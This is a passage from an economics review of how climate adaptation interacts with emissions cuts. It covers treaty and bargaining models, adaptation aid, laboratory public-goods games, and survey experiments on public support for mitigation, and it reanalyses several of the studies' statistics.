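In *Global environmental problems and the strategic choice of technology*, Buchholz and Konrad (1994) applied this idea to the technology for cutting emissions. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Konrad (1992) argues that a country may choose a technology that makes cuts expensive even when one that makes them cheaper is available at no extra cost. Other countries then cut more, as they do when a country neglects its power grid. If the countries negotiate, it also has a better fallback relative to its partner's.

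A simple example shows how strong the temptation can be. Suppose total cuts of Q are worth 10Q − Q²/2 to each of two countries, and each unit costs 4 to cut with the cheap technology and 5 with the expensive one. If both have the cheap technology and each chooses its own cuts independently, they cut 6 units in total, which I split equally for illustration. If A has the expensive technology and B has the cheap one, B cuts all 6 units.

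| Technology | A and B acting alone | A and B after bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Both cheap | 30 and 30 | 32 and 32 |
| A expensive, B cheap | 42 and 18 | 44 and 20 |
| Both expensive | 25 and 25 | 28.1 and 28.1 |

Each country does better with the expensive technology whatever the other chooses, so both choose it and end up worse off than if neither had. Bargaining reduces the loss, but each country still has an incentive to choose the expensive technology.

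The result is this extreme because each further unit of cuts costs a country the same as the last, so a small difference in cost between the countries shifts all the work to one of them. In the running example, where each further cut costs more than the last, a country doesn't gain from having bad technology. If neither country can adapt and A's cuts cost twice as much, A's welfare under the bargain falls from 0.5 to 0.46.

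Adaptation is a more tempting way to prepare for talks because it also protects the country that pays for it. The next table compares two improvements in A, starting from the running example without adaptation, in which each country gets 0.5 after bargaining.

| Improvement in A | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A becomes able to adapt | 0.253 | −0.110 | 0.143 |
| A's cost of cutting emissions halves | 0.059 | 0.141 | 0.200 |

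Cheaper emission cuts are worth more to the two countries together than the ability to adapt, but A would pay over four times as much for the ability to adapt as for cheaper cuts. When A can cut cheaply, B expects it to cut a lot even if the talks fail. B would then be better off without a deal than it otherwise would be, so it can demand more in the talks.

Kulakovskaya and Winkler (2020), in *Incentives for Technology Investments in International Climate Policy*, find the same bias with any number of differing countries. When one country gets better at adapting, the resulting adjustment in emissions adds to its gain. Better low-carbon or abatement technology lowers emissions, but the adjustment takes away part of the country's gain. Both results hold whether countries act alone, bargain or form a partial treaty.

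Kulakovskaya and Winkler also argue that a country with advanced low-carbon technology might turn down a further improvement even if it were free. Their example doesn't establish this for countries acting alone, because it assumes that damage rises linearly with emissions. Under that assumption, other countries would not react to the improvement, so nothing would offset the gain.

Bargaining also bears on Zehaie's warning that countries which agree on emissions may overbuild their walls beforehand. Suppose A and B can both adapt, and they build their walls before bargaining over emissions and payments. Each builds 0.8, compared with 0.667 at the joint optimum, because a higher wall leaves the other country worse off if talks fail. Each then emits 0.7 and gets a payoff of 0.660, compared with 0.667 at the joint optimum and 0.639 with early walls and no deal. Overbuilding loses about a quarter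 of the possible gain from an agreement, but walls and emissions are still lower than with no deal.

### Who stays in a treaty

Li and Rus study treaties without side payments among countries that differ in how much they gain from emitting, how exposed they are, how well their adaptation works and what it costs. They call the curvature term υ "net vulnerability" and assume it is positive, so countries never match one another's cuts.

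In their model, the least vulnerable members have the weakest reason to stay. In the running example, a two-country treaty is stable if both countries can adapt or if neither can. If only A can adapt, A gets 0.653 as a member and 0.702 if it leaves, so the treaty fails.

A very exposed country, by contrast, may be able to emit more inside a treaty than outside it. In the earlier case where damage matters four times as much and A can adapt for free, A emits 1 and B emits nothing when each country acts alone. At the joint optimum, each emits 0.333, so B can restart some production while total emissions fall by a third.

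Li and Rus also argue that adaptation technology becomes a public good inside a treaty, because when one member gets better at adapting, the treaty lets every member emit more and so all of them benefit. But the other members also suffer more damage from the higher total emissions. In the running example, when A becomes able to adapt, B's emissions at the joint optimum rise from 0.5 to 0.571, but B's welfare falls from 0.5 to 0.490.

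Defences built before negotiations can also reduce the benefit of a treaty. If A and B have each built walls of 0.8 expecting no treaty, cooperating on emissions raises each country's welfare by 0.020, compared with 0.027 if they could still adjust their walls. Li and Rus reach a similar conclusion for identical countries, although their 2014 draft leaves out the proof.

Li and Rus describe a model by Lazkano, Marrouch and Nkuiya in which some countries can adapt cheaply and others can't. In this model, the difference in adaptation costs can lead more countries to join a treaty, in some cases all of them, so narrowing the difference could harm cooperation.

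The cost of adapting affects a country's interest in a treaty through two channels: how much it emits behind its own defences, and how it reacts to other countries' emissions. To see how they interact, let damage be (ω − a)E²/2 and let adaptation cost ca²/2. A country then adapts E²/(2c), and its curvature term is

υ = ω − 3E²/(2c).

With this formula, υ is negative if adaptation removes more than a third of the country's damage. Free-riding is therefore stronger where adaptation is expensive than where it is cheap enough for countries to match one another's cuts.

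If adaptation becomes cheaper in the high-cost countries, they emit more because they are better protected, so a treaty has to require larger cuts from them. But they may also start to match other countries' cuts, which makes leaving a treaty less attractive. Participation can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. The one-third threshold is specific to this damage function.

In the published version of their paper, *Climate Change Adaptation and International Mitigation Agreements with Heterogeneous Countries*, Li and Rus (2019) conclude that differences in vulnerability deter cooperation and that more effective adaptation in highly vulnerable countries can encourage it.

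### When a donor gains from adaptation aid

Governments launched the Green Climate Fund at the Durban climate conference in 2011 with the stated aim of balancing its funding between adaptation and emissions cuts. According to Heuson and colleagues, many developing countries took this to mean that about half the money should go to adaptation.

Suppose that A gives B the technology to adapt, at no cost to itself, and B then pays for its own walls.

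| | A's welfare | B's welfare | Total emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid, each acts alone | 0.702 | 0.339 | 1.455 |
| No aid, joint optimum | 0.653 | 0.490 | 1.143 |
| Aid, each acts alone | 0.640 | 0.640 | 1.6 |
| Aid, joint optimum | 0.667 | 0.667 | 1.333 |

If the countries act alone, aid nearly doubles B's welfare, but B raises its emissions from 0.636 to 0.8 and A loses 0.062. If the countries are already committed to the joint optimum, A gains 0.014 because it no longer has to cut emissions as deeply to protect B.

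Aid also makes the treaty stable, since A would now get only 0.640 by leaving. But A would have done better, with 0.702, by keeping the technology to itself and staying out. Aid can therefore make a treaty possible without giving the donor a selfish reason to provide it.

A could instead offer the technology in return for deeper cuts. If B agrees to emit 0.4 while A emits 0.8, A gets 0.78 and B gets 0.46. Total emissions fall to 1.2, and both countries do better than they would without aid, even if B could pay A in money.

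The bargain is hard to sustain because once B has the technology, its best response is to go back to emitting 0.8, which would leave A with 0.640. Annual funding gives a donor more leverage than a finished sea wall or a technique the recipient has learned, because the donor can stop paying.

The effect of aid on emissions also depends on its form. In this model, a fixed grant leaves emissions unchanged if the recipient already pays for its own adaptation, because the grant doesn't change the cost of the next unit of wall. A subsidy lowers that cost. If both countries can adapt and A pays half of B's adaptation bill, B builds more and emits more, and total emissions rise from 1.6 to 1.655.

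The result changes if A promises the subsidy before anyone chooses emissions and B adapts afterwards. A then knows that each extra tonne will increase its subsidy bill, so it cuts its own emissions from 0.8 to 0.714, and the total falls slightly, to 1.582. Heuson and colleagues mention that funding may make it matter whether countries adapt at the same time as they emit or later, which usually makes no difference. One way this can happen is that the donor becomes liable for some of the recipient's damage. Under either timing, A ends up with about 0.46 instead of 0.64, and a cash gift of the same size would leave both countries better off than the subsidy.

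All of these effects on emissions depend on how much the recipient emits. Many of the countries most in need of adaptation emit very little, so protecting them would hardly change global emissions. Adaptation aid to a large emitter is a more serious concern, and Kulakovskaya and Winkler recommend transferring low-carbon or abatement technology instead, other things being equal. That advice is meant to limit emissions, and following it would do little to protect a country that is already flooding.

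### Adaptation technology for members only

Adaptation aid may encourage more countries to join a treaty if only members can receive it. Li and Rus propose a shared research centre whose results go only to members, so that countries outside the treaty miss out on better adaptation.

In the running example with three countries that can all adapt, each gets 0.471 in a full treaty. A country that leaves and keeps its ability to adapt gets 0.521, so the treaty is unstable. If leaving meant losing that ability, the country would get only 0.082, so it would stay. A much milder penalty would also keep it in the treaty, provided that leaving raised the country's weight on climate damage by about 11 per cent.

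The threat is also credible in the narrow sense that the other members would gain by carrying it out. They each get 0.449 if the country that left can't adapt and 0.361 if it can, because it emits less when it can't adapt. But they would be leaving people exposed to floods to pressure their government. Many kinds of adaptation are also hard to withhold, since other countries can copy a dike or replant a seed. Access to forecasts, specialist equipment or continuing finance is easier to restrict.

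### Estimates for world regions

Li and Rus test the members-only idea with a simulation based on national income, emissions and estimated climate costs. They sort countries into ten groups and pick one country to represent each. The only stable treaty has four members. It lowers emissions by 5.1 per cent and raises welfare by 0.9 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent and 2 per cent under full cooperation.

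The four-member treaty achieves less than its size suggests. According to the parameters in the 2014 draft, two of the members together produce less than 0.1 per cent of total emissions, so they give up almost nothing by joining. The other two make practically all the cuts, which makes the treaty little different from the familiar two-member one.

Li and Rus then suppose that any country joining the treaty becomes 10 per cent less vulnerable. Five of the six outsiders would now gain by joining. Li and Rus consider each outsider separately and assume that the existing members are committed to staying, so the result doesn't show that a treaty of nine countries would be stable.

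The same parameters imply that most countries would react only weakly to each other's emissions cuts. If the others cut their emissions by 100 tonnes, the largest emitter would raise its own by about 12.5 tonnes, and no other country would raise its own by more than about 0.3 tonnes. These figures assume that each country can adjust its adaptation. Reactions would be stronger if adaptation were already fixed, but the draft doesn't estimate exposure and adaptation separately, so the difference can't be calculated from it.

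*Climate Policy under Spatial Heat Transport* (Cai, Brock and colleagues, 2019) uses a much more detailed model of the climate and the economy. The model divides the world at 30 degrees north into two regions, the North and the Tropic-South, and includes rising seas, thawing permafrost and the risk of an abrupt change in Atlantic Ocean circulation. The table gives the carbon tax each region would set in 2015, in dollars per tonne of carbon.

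| | North | Tropic-South |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation, no adaptation | 855 | 601 |
| Cooperation, with adaptation | 454 | 318 |
| No cooperation, no adaptation | 400 | 299 |
| No cooperation, with adaptation | 185 | 152 |

Adaptation roughly halves the tax whether or not the regions cooperate. Most of the fall is therefore not a free-riding effect.

Adaptation makes free-riding slightly worse relative to the cooperative tax. When the North acts alone, its tax is 47 per cent of its cooperative tax without adaptation and 41 per cent with it. For the Tropic-South, the share falls from 50 to 48 per cent. The change is larger in a version of the model that leaves out the risk of an abrupt ocean change, where the North's share falls from 64 to 45 per cent.

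These comparisons are imperfect because capital can move between the regions when they cooperate but not when they act alone. If capital can't move in either case, the cooperative taxes with adaptation are $540 in the North and $275 in the Tropic-South. The tax each region sets when acting alone is then 34 per cent of its cooperative tax in the North and 55 per cent in the Tropic-South.

Modelling only two regions also understates the free-rider problem among some 200 countries, because each region in the model counts the damage to everyone inside it. The model uses the same formula for the cost of adapting in both regions, and avoiding half of all climate damage costs a little under 1 per cent of output. Cai and colleagues expect poorer areas to adopt measures such as air conditioning more slowly, so the model probably makes adaptation look too easy in the Tropic-South.

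Both regions adapt more when they don't cooperate, because the world is then hotter. They don't do it to gain an advantage. Each region chooses its level of adaptation afresh every year, so it can't use defences it has already built to influence the other's later emissions.

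## Laboratory games with a private way to protect oneself

The treaty models treat each country as a single player that looks after its own interests. Economists and psychologists have put people, mostly students, in similar positions to test whether they behave this way. In a typical game, four players each receive some money and face a possible loss. They can pay into a shared fund that makes the loss less likely for everyone (mitigation) or buy protection that reduces only their own loss (adaptation). The group does best if everyone pays into the shared fund, but a selfish player would put nothing into it.

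Real players usually contribute something even when purely selfish players would contribute nothing, so private protection could reduce cooperation. Even if it does, players may not end up worse off, because protection also reduces their losses. Testing either effect requires comparing groups that can buy protection with groups that can't, and some of the experiments don't include both.

### High and low vulnerability

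In *Climate Change in a Public Goods Game*, Hasson, Löfgren and Visser (2009) asked students in Cape Town to imagine themselves as policymakers. Each started with 100 rand and chose once whether to spend a separate budget entirely on mitigation or entirely on adaptation. A disaster was certain if nobody mitigated, and each player who mitigated made it 17.5 percentage points less likely. The disaster cost a player who had not adapted 80 rand in the low-vulnerability treatment and 120 rand in the high-vulnerability treatment. Adaptation removed just under half of that cost. The table gives a player's expected payoff in rand.

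| Others who mitigate | Low: adapt | Low: mitigate | High: adapt | High: mitigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 34 | 37 | 1 |
| 1 | 65 | 48 | 48 | 22 |
| 2 | 73 | 62 | 59 | 43 |
| 3 | 80 | 76 | 70 | 64 |

Adapting pays better whatever the others do, so theory predicts no mitigation in either treatment, but 28 per cent of players mitigated when vulnerability was low and 25 per cent when it was high. The difference is not significant, but with 32 players in each treatment, the data are also consistent with a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. *Treatment effects of Climate Change risk on mitigation and adaptation behaviour* (2012), by the same researchers, also reports no significant difference.

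Both papers stress the role of trust, but the evidence for it in the 2009 version is weak. Players who disagreed that most people can be trusted were less likely to mitigate (p = 0.09), but those who strongly disagreed did not differ significantly from those who agreed. About 60 per cent of players said they would mitigate if all three others did, but they answered after making their real choice and were not paid for accuracy. In the low-vulnerability treatment, 47 per cent said they would mitigate even if nobody else did, although only 28 per cent had just chosen to mitigate in the real game.

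Every player in this game could adapt, so it can't show whether the option to adapt reduces mitigation.

### Adding the option to adapt

*The Role of Non-Binding Pledges in Social Dilemmas with Mitigation and Adaptation* (McEvoy, Haller and Blanco, 2022) does make that comparison. In its experiment, 192 students in Innsbruck played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, a player had 10 tokens, could keep any they didn't spend, and faced a possible loss of 20. Each token spent on mitigation made the loss 2.5 percentage points less likely for the whole group, so 40 tokens removed the risk. In half the groups, players could also spend tokens on adaptation, each of which reduced their own loss by 1.5.

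A token spent on mitigation is worth two tokens to the group but only half a token to the player who spends it, so selfish players never mitigate. If they can adapt, they spend all their tokens on adaptation and end each round 5 tokens down instead of 10. In theory, then, the option to adapt leaves mitigation at zero and makes everyone better off.

The table shows what players spent on average. In half the groups of each kind, the players first announced how much they meant to spend on mitigation.

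| Treatment | Mitigation, round 1 | Adaptation, round 1 | Mitigation, all rounds | Adaptation, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation, no pledges | 6.69 | – | 5.74 | – |
| Adaptation, no pledges | 5.44 | 2.77 | 4.49 | 4.11 |
| No adaptation, pledges | 7.42 | – | 6.36 | – |
| Adaptation, pledges | 7.31 | 1.40 | 5.40 | 3.51 |

Without pledges, the option to adapt lowered first-round mitigation by 1.25 tokens, or 19 per cent. The paper reports a p-value below 0.01 for this effect, but its standard errors imply about 0.06, and its regression about 0.04. Over all ten rounds, the regression estimate is almost the same (−1.20 tokens, compared with −1.24 in the first round), but it is no longer statistically significant. The uncertainty is greater because members of a group influence one another and each treatment had only 12 groups. The best guess is still that the option to adapt reduced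 mitigation by about a fifth.

Much of the drop may have come from players expecting less of each other. Those who could adapt expected the other three to contribute 18.7 tokens in total, compared with 21.8 where nobody could adapt. Players contributed about 0.3 tokens more for each extra token they expected from the others, which would account for three quarters of the first-round drop. Causation could also run the other way, since people who plan to give little may assume that others will too.

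Players spent far less on adaptation than the 10 tokens that theory predicts, which could reflect self-interest as well as public spirit. Adaptation returns more than it costs only if the other players contribute fewer than about 13 tokens in total. A selfish player who expected them to contribute 18.7 would have got back about 0.8 of a token for each one spent on adaptation, and so would have kept the money.

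The published averages also allow an estimate of welfare. In the first round, players without the option to adapt lost about 3.3 tokens on average, and players with it lost about 5. Theory predicted that the option would leave players 5 tokens better off, but it left them nearly 2 worse off, because players without it cooperated a good deal and the option reduced that cooperation. The averages aren't enough to tell whether players were also worse off over all ten rounds. Adaptation is worth more in groups that mitigate little, so the result depends on which groups the heavy adapters were in.

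### Pledges

McEvoy and colleagues expected non-binding pledges to work better when players could adapt, even though such pledges shouldn't affect selfish players. A pledge might lead others to expect more mitigation, which would make adaptation less useful to them. They would then adapt less, and with less protection they would have more reason to mitigate.

In the first round, pledges raised mitigation by 1.87 tokens where players could adapt and by 0.73 where they couldn't. Only the first effect is significant. But the hypothesis is about the difference between the two effects, which is not significant (p is about 0.18, calculated from the published standard errors). Over ten rounds, the effect of pledges with adaptation shrinks to 0.91 tokens and is not significant either.

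In the first round, most players gave at least what they had pledged: 75 per cent of those who could not adapt and 81 per cent of those who could. Later, players gave less than they had pledged. Over the whole game, those who could adapt pledged 6.9 tokens on average and gave 5.4. Players also gave slightly less to the collective effort after a round in which the loss had occurred.

*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested pledges alongside financial penalties and peer evaluation, both separately and together. The voluntary agreements did not cut emissions. Together, the two experiments give little reason to expect pledges to make up for any emission cuts lost because of adaptation.

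### Unequal losses

Countries differ in how much they stand to lose. Blanco, Dutcher and Haller (2014), in *To mitigate or to adapt?*, gave 148 students a loss of either 15 or 25 tokens and had them play 20 rounds in groups of four. Nine groups contained only players with the low loss, ten only players with the high loss, and 18 had two of each. Players divided 10 tokens among three funds in each round:

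- a profit fund, which returned one token for each token invested
- mitigation, which made the loss 3 percentage points less likely for everyone
- adaptation, which reduced the player's own loss by 1.1 tokens

Selfish players would put everything into adaptation and end each round 4 tokens down if their loss is low and 14 down if it is high. But adaptation is only just worth buying, and once the group has put more than three tokens into mitigation, the profit fund returns more than adaptation. The group does best if each player puts about eight tokens into mitigation and the rest into the profit fund.

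| Players | Profit fund | Adaptation | Mitigation | Result per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low loss, all alike | 5.05 | 3.23 | 1.71 | −3.8 |
| High loss, all alike | 4.88 | 1.80 | 3.32 | −8.8 |
| Low loss, mixed group | 6.57 | 1.83 | 1.61 | −3.0 |
| High loss, mixed group | 5.06 | 2.31 | 2.63 | −11.5 |

When everyone in a group had the same loss, players with the high loss mitigated about twice as much as those with the low loss. Hasson and colleagues found no such effect in their Cape Town game, perhaps because more vulnerable players in that game gave up more by choosing mitigation over adaptation. In this game, more vulnerable players gave up less by mitigating, because a token of mitigation was worth 0.75 to a player with the high loss and 0.45 to a player with the low loss.

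Groups with low losses gained almost nothing from cooperating. They lost 3.8 tokens per round, compared with the 4 they would have lost if everyone had adapted and nobody had mitigated.

In mixed groups, players facing the low loss took advantage of their partners. They mitigated about as little as before, but moved money from adaptation to the profit fund because their partners' mitigation had made the loss less likely. Players facing the high loss mitigated somewhat less than in groups where everyone faced the high loss (p = 0.07). This difference disappears after controlling for their group's contributions in the previous round, so they seem to have been responding to low contributions. They also ended up nearly 3 tokens a round worse off than in those groups. Li and Rus's treaty model likewise predicts that the least vulnerable members have the weakest reason to cooperate.

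The evidence linking vulnerability to adaptation is weaker. In the 2014 version, groups with low losses adapt most. The published article, *Social Dilemmas with Public and Private Insurance Against Losses* (2019), adds treatments in which players face a guaranteed loss instead of a risk, and finds no significant difference in private protection between players with different losses. It still finds that people buy more protection when they expect the group to contribute less. As in the Cape Town game, everyone could adapt, so neither version measures the effect of having the option to adapt.

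### Going it alone

Protection is partial in the games so far, but psychologists have also studied protection that solves a player's problem completely. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *Individual solutions to shared problems create a modern tragedy of the commons*, compare this situation to one where villagers can build a dam around the village or around their own house.

Each of four players received 100 points over ten rounds. If the group put 160 points into a shared pool, everyone was protected. A player could also buy protection for themselves alone, at a price that varied from 40 to 80 points. Anyone unprotected at the end lost all the points they had kept.

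The game has more than one equilibrium. If everyone pays 40 into the shared pool, each player keeps 60 and nobody gains by switching alone. If everyone buys private protection, nobody gains by switching alone either, because one player can't fill the pool. The shared solution costs each player less whenever private protection costs more than 40.

People were willing to pay a large premium to avoid depending on others. Groups tended to cooperate only once private protection cost more than about 68 points, or 70 per cent more than a fair share of the pool. At a price of 80 points, 80 per cent of players solved the problem together, while at 40 points, 99 per cent solved it alone.

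In a separate task, players divided money between themselves and a stranger. Their generosity did not correlate with how much they spent on private protection, so that spending was not simply selfish. Fear that the group would fail is a plausible motive, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a preference for independence.

Letting players fine one another led more of them to solve the problem together but left groups poorer overall. Each point spent on a fine took three from the target. Players mostly fined those who had protected themselves alone, some of whom fined the biggest contributors in return.

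*Self-reliance crowds out group cooperation and increases wealth inequality* (Gross, Veistola and colleagues, 2020) added the missing comparison by including rounds in which nobody could buy private protection. The 200 participants played in 50 groups of four. In half the groups, each player had 90 points per round. In the others, two players had 120 and two had 60. The shared target was 180 points, and private protection was either unavailable or cost 75, 65, 55 or 45 points.

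When private protection was unavailable, 78 per cent of groups reached the shared target. The success rate fell steadily as protection became cheaper. At a price of 45, none of the equal groups and 26 per cent of the unequal groups reached the target.

In unequal groups, the two poorer players had 120 points between them, so they could not reach 180 without help. Neither could afford private protection when it cost 65 or 75. If both richer players chose private protection, the poorer ones lost whatever they had kept. Richer players often contributed nothing, while poorer ones put most of their points into the shared pool and still ran the greatest risk of losing everything. The gap in earnings widened as private protection became cheaper.

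In this experiment, unlike the 2019 one, richer players who were more generous in the separate task contributed more to the shared pool. This is probably because a richer player who chose private protection could now leave others with no way to protect themselves.

### When private protection makes people better off

Equal groups were probably better off when cooperation collapsed at the lowest price of private protection, 45 points. A fair share of the shared target was also 45 points, so private protection cost the same and carried no risk that others would fail to pay. At that price, 93 per cent of players in equal groups protected themselves, so the average player kept at most 42 points. When the shared pool was the only option, the success rate was 78 per cent, so the average player kept at most 35.

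Private protection does the most harm at intermediate prices, where it is cheap enough to tempt people but much more expensive than cooperating. Gross and De Dreu found that waste was highest in this range. Averaged over all prices, groups could have saved 45 points by coordinating on the shared pool. A fall in contributions is a poor measure of lost welfare, because when protection is very cheap, cooperation can disappear without making the group worse off, provided that everyone can afford the protection.

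Some groups might do better by agreeing to limit private protection. *Voluntary restrictions on self-reliance increase cooperation and mitigate wealth inequality* (Gross and Böhm, 2020) found both effects stated in its title. Such an agreement resembles a treaty whose members promise to build lower sea walls, but no game has tested what happens when players can later break the promise.

*An outside individual option increases optimism and facilitates collaboration* reports that the option to act alone can even help cooperation when groups form flexibly, so that people who don't want to take part can stay out. It attributes the conflict with Gross and De Dreu's results to differences in how much people who act alone still affect the group. In the dam game, they affect it a lot, because the target stays at 160 points however few people are left to contribute. Climate change is closer to the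 dam game, since a country that relies on its sea walls keeps emitting into the same atmosphere.

### How closely the games match the models

All these games assume that protection benefits only its buyer, and they test how people respond to having that option. Students cooperate far more than selfish players would, and the two experiments with a proper comparison suggest that private protection reduces this cooperation somewhat. The cause may differ from the one in the climate models, which is lower marginal damage. In McEvoy and colleagues' game, selfish players would not mitigate at all, with or without protection, so the drop must come from weaker motives to cooperate or lower expectations of others.

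In most of the games, players choose mitigation and protection at the same time, which corresponds to late adaptation in the models. None compares this with a version in which players build their protection first and then decide how much to contribute, so the experiments have not tested the argument that early sea walls commit a country to smaller cuts. Gross and De Dreu's game comes closest, because players could see how much each of the others had already put into private protection and could not take back their own investments, but the experiment did not vary the timing.

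The games also cannot be used to estimate the curvature term υ, because the experimenters choose the damage function. In McEvoy and colleagues' game, damage falls linearly with total mitigation for any given amount of adaptation, which is the form that produces matched cuts in the climate models. The dam games differ from the real climate because a contribution is worth nothing unless the group reaches its target, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide adds to warming.

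Players did match one another's contributions. But in the first round of McEvoy and colleagues' game, contributions rose with what players expected others to give about as strongly when nobody could adapt as when everyone could, so reciprocity is a better explanation than the option to adapt. If governments behave in the same way, one country's cuts could encourage others to cut even where υ is positive. They may not, because governments have to justify their spending at home, unlike students giving away a few euros.

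The players also couldn't sign or leave a treaty, so the experiments don't test how large a stable coalition can be. McEvoy and colleagues think their results are most informative about medium-sized groups, such as a community deciding whether to build dikes or manage its forests against wildfire. They consider international negotiations more complex.

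## Public opinion and government policy

A government that wants to cut emissions usually needs voters who will accept the cost. Adaptation could weaken that support even if no official works out a best response to other countries' emissions. People who expect a sea wall to protect them may stop thinking expensive cuts are worthwhile. But plans for a sea wall also remind people that the sea is rising, which might make them more willing to support cuts.

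*Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) calls the first possibility risk compensation and the second risk salience. Researchers test which is stronger by giving randomly chosen groups different things to read or watch, then asking how strongly they support emissions cuts.

### Experiments that mention adaptation

Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014), in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*, asked some participants about sea-level rise and how their community could adapt to it. These participants were more willing to cut their personal emissions than a group that was not asked these questions, regardless of how strongly they believed in climate change. There was weaker evidence that they also supported mitigation more in general.

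Carrico and colleagues gave people a news article about an irrigation technology. One version described it as a way to improve efficiency, another as a way to reduce emissions and a third as protection against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce these effects. Neither experiment showed any sign that reading about adaptation reduces support for mitigation. But support for the subsidy is an odd measure of support for mitigation, since people who read the drought version may have wanted protection from drought rather than lower emissions.

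Urban and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments in four countries. According to *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture* (Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti, 2025), attitudes to mitigation improved in two of the five when people thought about adaptation first. Thinking about mitigation first had no effect on attitudes to adaptation.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, showed 2,000 Americans a newspaper-style article about a proposed rise in petrol tax. The article had four versions, which The Conversation's *Don't be afraid to talk about the costs* describes. The first warned only that failing to slow climate change could bring an "environmental catastrophe". The second said that extreme weather would raise electricity bills, the third put the increase at $500 a year, and the fourth mentioned both food and electricity prices. Support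 for the tax was slightly higher among people who read about costs, especially when the costs were specific.

The models would predict the same result. If cheaper adaptation leads a country to emit more, then people who learn that adaptation will be expensive should be keener to cut emissions. A harder test would be to tell people that adaptation is cheap and works well.

Byfuglien and colleagues ran an experiment in 2023 with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato growers. It concerned cover crops, which are grown alongside or after the main crop to protect the soil. Some growers watched a 90-second video that presented cover crops as a way to reduce farming's contribution to climate change. Others watched a video that presented them as a way to protect their own farms, and the rest watched nothing. The growers rated their support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions on a seven-point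 scale.

| Group | Support before | Support after | Share in favour after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No video | 4.5 | 4.47 | 54% |
| Mitigation video | 4.6 | 4.80 | 66% |
| Adaptation video | 4.8 | 4.92 | 75% |

Byfuglien and colleagues conclude that the adaptation video raised support, because the final gap of 0.45 between the group that watched it and the group that saw no video is statistically significant. But about 0.3 of that gap existed before anyone watched a video. This initial difference could easily be due to chance, but the main analysis doesn't adjust for it. Subtracting it would leave a gain of only about 0.15. The results for the two videos were also not significantly different from each other, so any gain may come from watching a film about farming and climate rather than from hearing about adaptation.

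The videos made no difference to what farmers did. Between 15 and 17 per cent of each group later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops, although about half of all the farmers had said they intended to.

### When people have to choose

The experiments discussed so far let people support both adaptation and mitigation. *Balancing Climate Change Mitigation and National Adaptation* (Heckenhahn, Feldhaus and Löschel, 2024) reports a November 2023 experiment in which 2,182 Germans had to trade one off against the other. Each participant divided €10 between mitigation projects in various countries and adaptation projects in Germany, and could not keep any of it. The researchers paid out one in ten of these decisions.

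Most participants first read that heatwaves, floods and droughts could increase, either slightly or drastically. The text covered either Germany in the current decade or the whole world up to 2100. The table gives the average amount that went to mitigation, in euros.

| Subject of the text | Slight increase | Drastic increase |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, this decade | 5.77 | 5.33 |
| The world, up to 2100 | 5.51 | 5.87 |

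People who read the alarming text about Germany gave about €0.43 less to mitigation than those who read the mild one, whereas the alarming text about the world raised the amount by €0.36. Heckenhahn and colleagues warn that campaigns stressing local damage may push people towards adaptation.

However, 188 participants who read neither kind of text gave €5.30 to mitigation, almost the same amount as those who read the alarming text about Germany. The mild text may therefore have moved people towards mitigation while the alarming one had no effect. This comparison is rough because the group of 188 was small and had a different mix of ages and sexes.

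The experiment measured priorities within a fixed budget, so it can't show whether people who gave more to adaptation wanted fewer emissions cuts or would have been happy to pay for both. It also varied how bad the climate would get, not how well adaptation would work.

Party loyalty made a much bigger difference than the texts. Green voters gave 65 per cent of the money to mitigation, while voters for the far-right AfD gave 46 per cent. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports two preregistered experiments in which Americans' preference between adaptation and mitigation also depended on their party, as well as on how the researchers described adaptation.

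A much larger experiment tested a similar worry about geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet or removing carbon dioxide from the air. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* measures the behaviour of about 340,000 Facebook users rather than their stated views. Reading about geoengineering mostly didn't change people's interest in a large American environmental charity, although extreme messengers and wording did.

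### What a short text can show

Together, the experiments give little reason to fear that merely mentioning adaptation turns people against emissions cuts. They provide much less evidence about what happens when a country builds defences.

One problem is that the texts often describe danger and protection together. The questions in Evans and colleagues' experiment mentioned both sea-level rise and ways to adapt to it, so either could have caused the result. A cleaner experiment would describe the same flood risk to everyone, tell only half of them that national defences will hold, and then ask everyone about costly national emissions cuts.

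It's also unclear how much reminding people of the danger achieves. Farmers who watched Byfuglien and colleagues' adaptation video became more concerned about local climate impacts, as the risk salience hypothesis predicts. But Dechezleprêtre and Stantcheva (2022) surveyed people in 20 countries and found that telling them about the impacts of climate change did not raise support for climate policy, while explaining how the policies work and who benefits did.

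Real defences could also have political effects that would take years to appear and that no short text can reproduce. Coastal homeowners might stop lobbying for emissions cuts once they had a sea wall, or the cost of the wall might leave less money for clean energy. But building the wall might also win the government voters' trust and make a carbon tax easier to pass.

### How governments came to accept adaptation

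Long before these experiments, many environmentalists feared that discussing adaptation would weaken the case for cutting emissions, which helps explain why the subject was nearly taboo in the climate talks of the 1990s. Hötte and Jee (2022) note in *Knowledge for a warmer world* that the same fear lay behind ethical objections to research on adaptation and geoengineering.

The reluctance faded as it became clear that some warming was unavoidable. At Marrakesh in 2001, governments agreed to set up funds to help developing countries adapt. At Cancún in 2010, they adopted a framework that encouraged countries to draw up national adaptation plans.

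This history shows that people feared the effect, but it doesn't show whether they were right. If adaptation does weaken emissions policy, the change should have made governments less ambitious than they would otherwise have been. However, solar and wind power became far cheaper over the same period, which made emissions cuts easier, so we can't tell from the trend in climate policy whether adaptation weakened it.

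In *Does mitigation shape adaptation?*, Lee, Yang and Blok compared European cities at the same point in time. Cities with more mitigation policy also tended to have more adaptation policy, after accounting for local climate risks and national rules on adaptation.

This finding is a poor test of the game-theoretic models because each city produces a small share of global emissions. Cutting its own emissions barely reduces the climate damage a city suffers, with or without flood defences. Cities that cut emissions must have other reasons, such as cleaner air, lower energy bills or national targets, and flood defences don't weaken those reasons.

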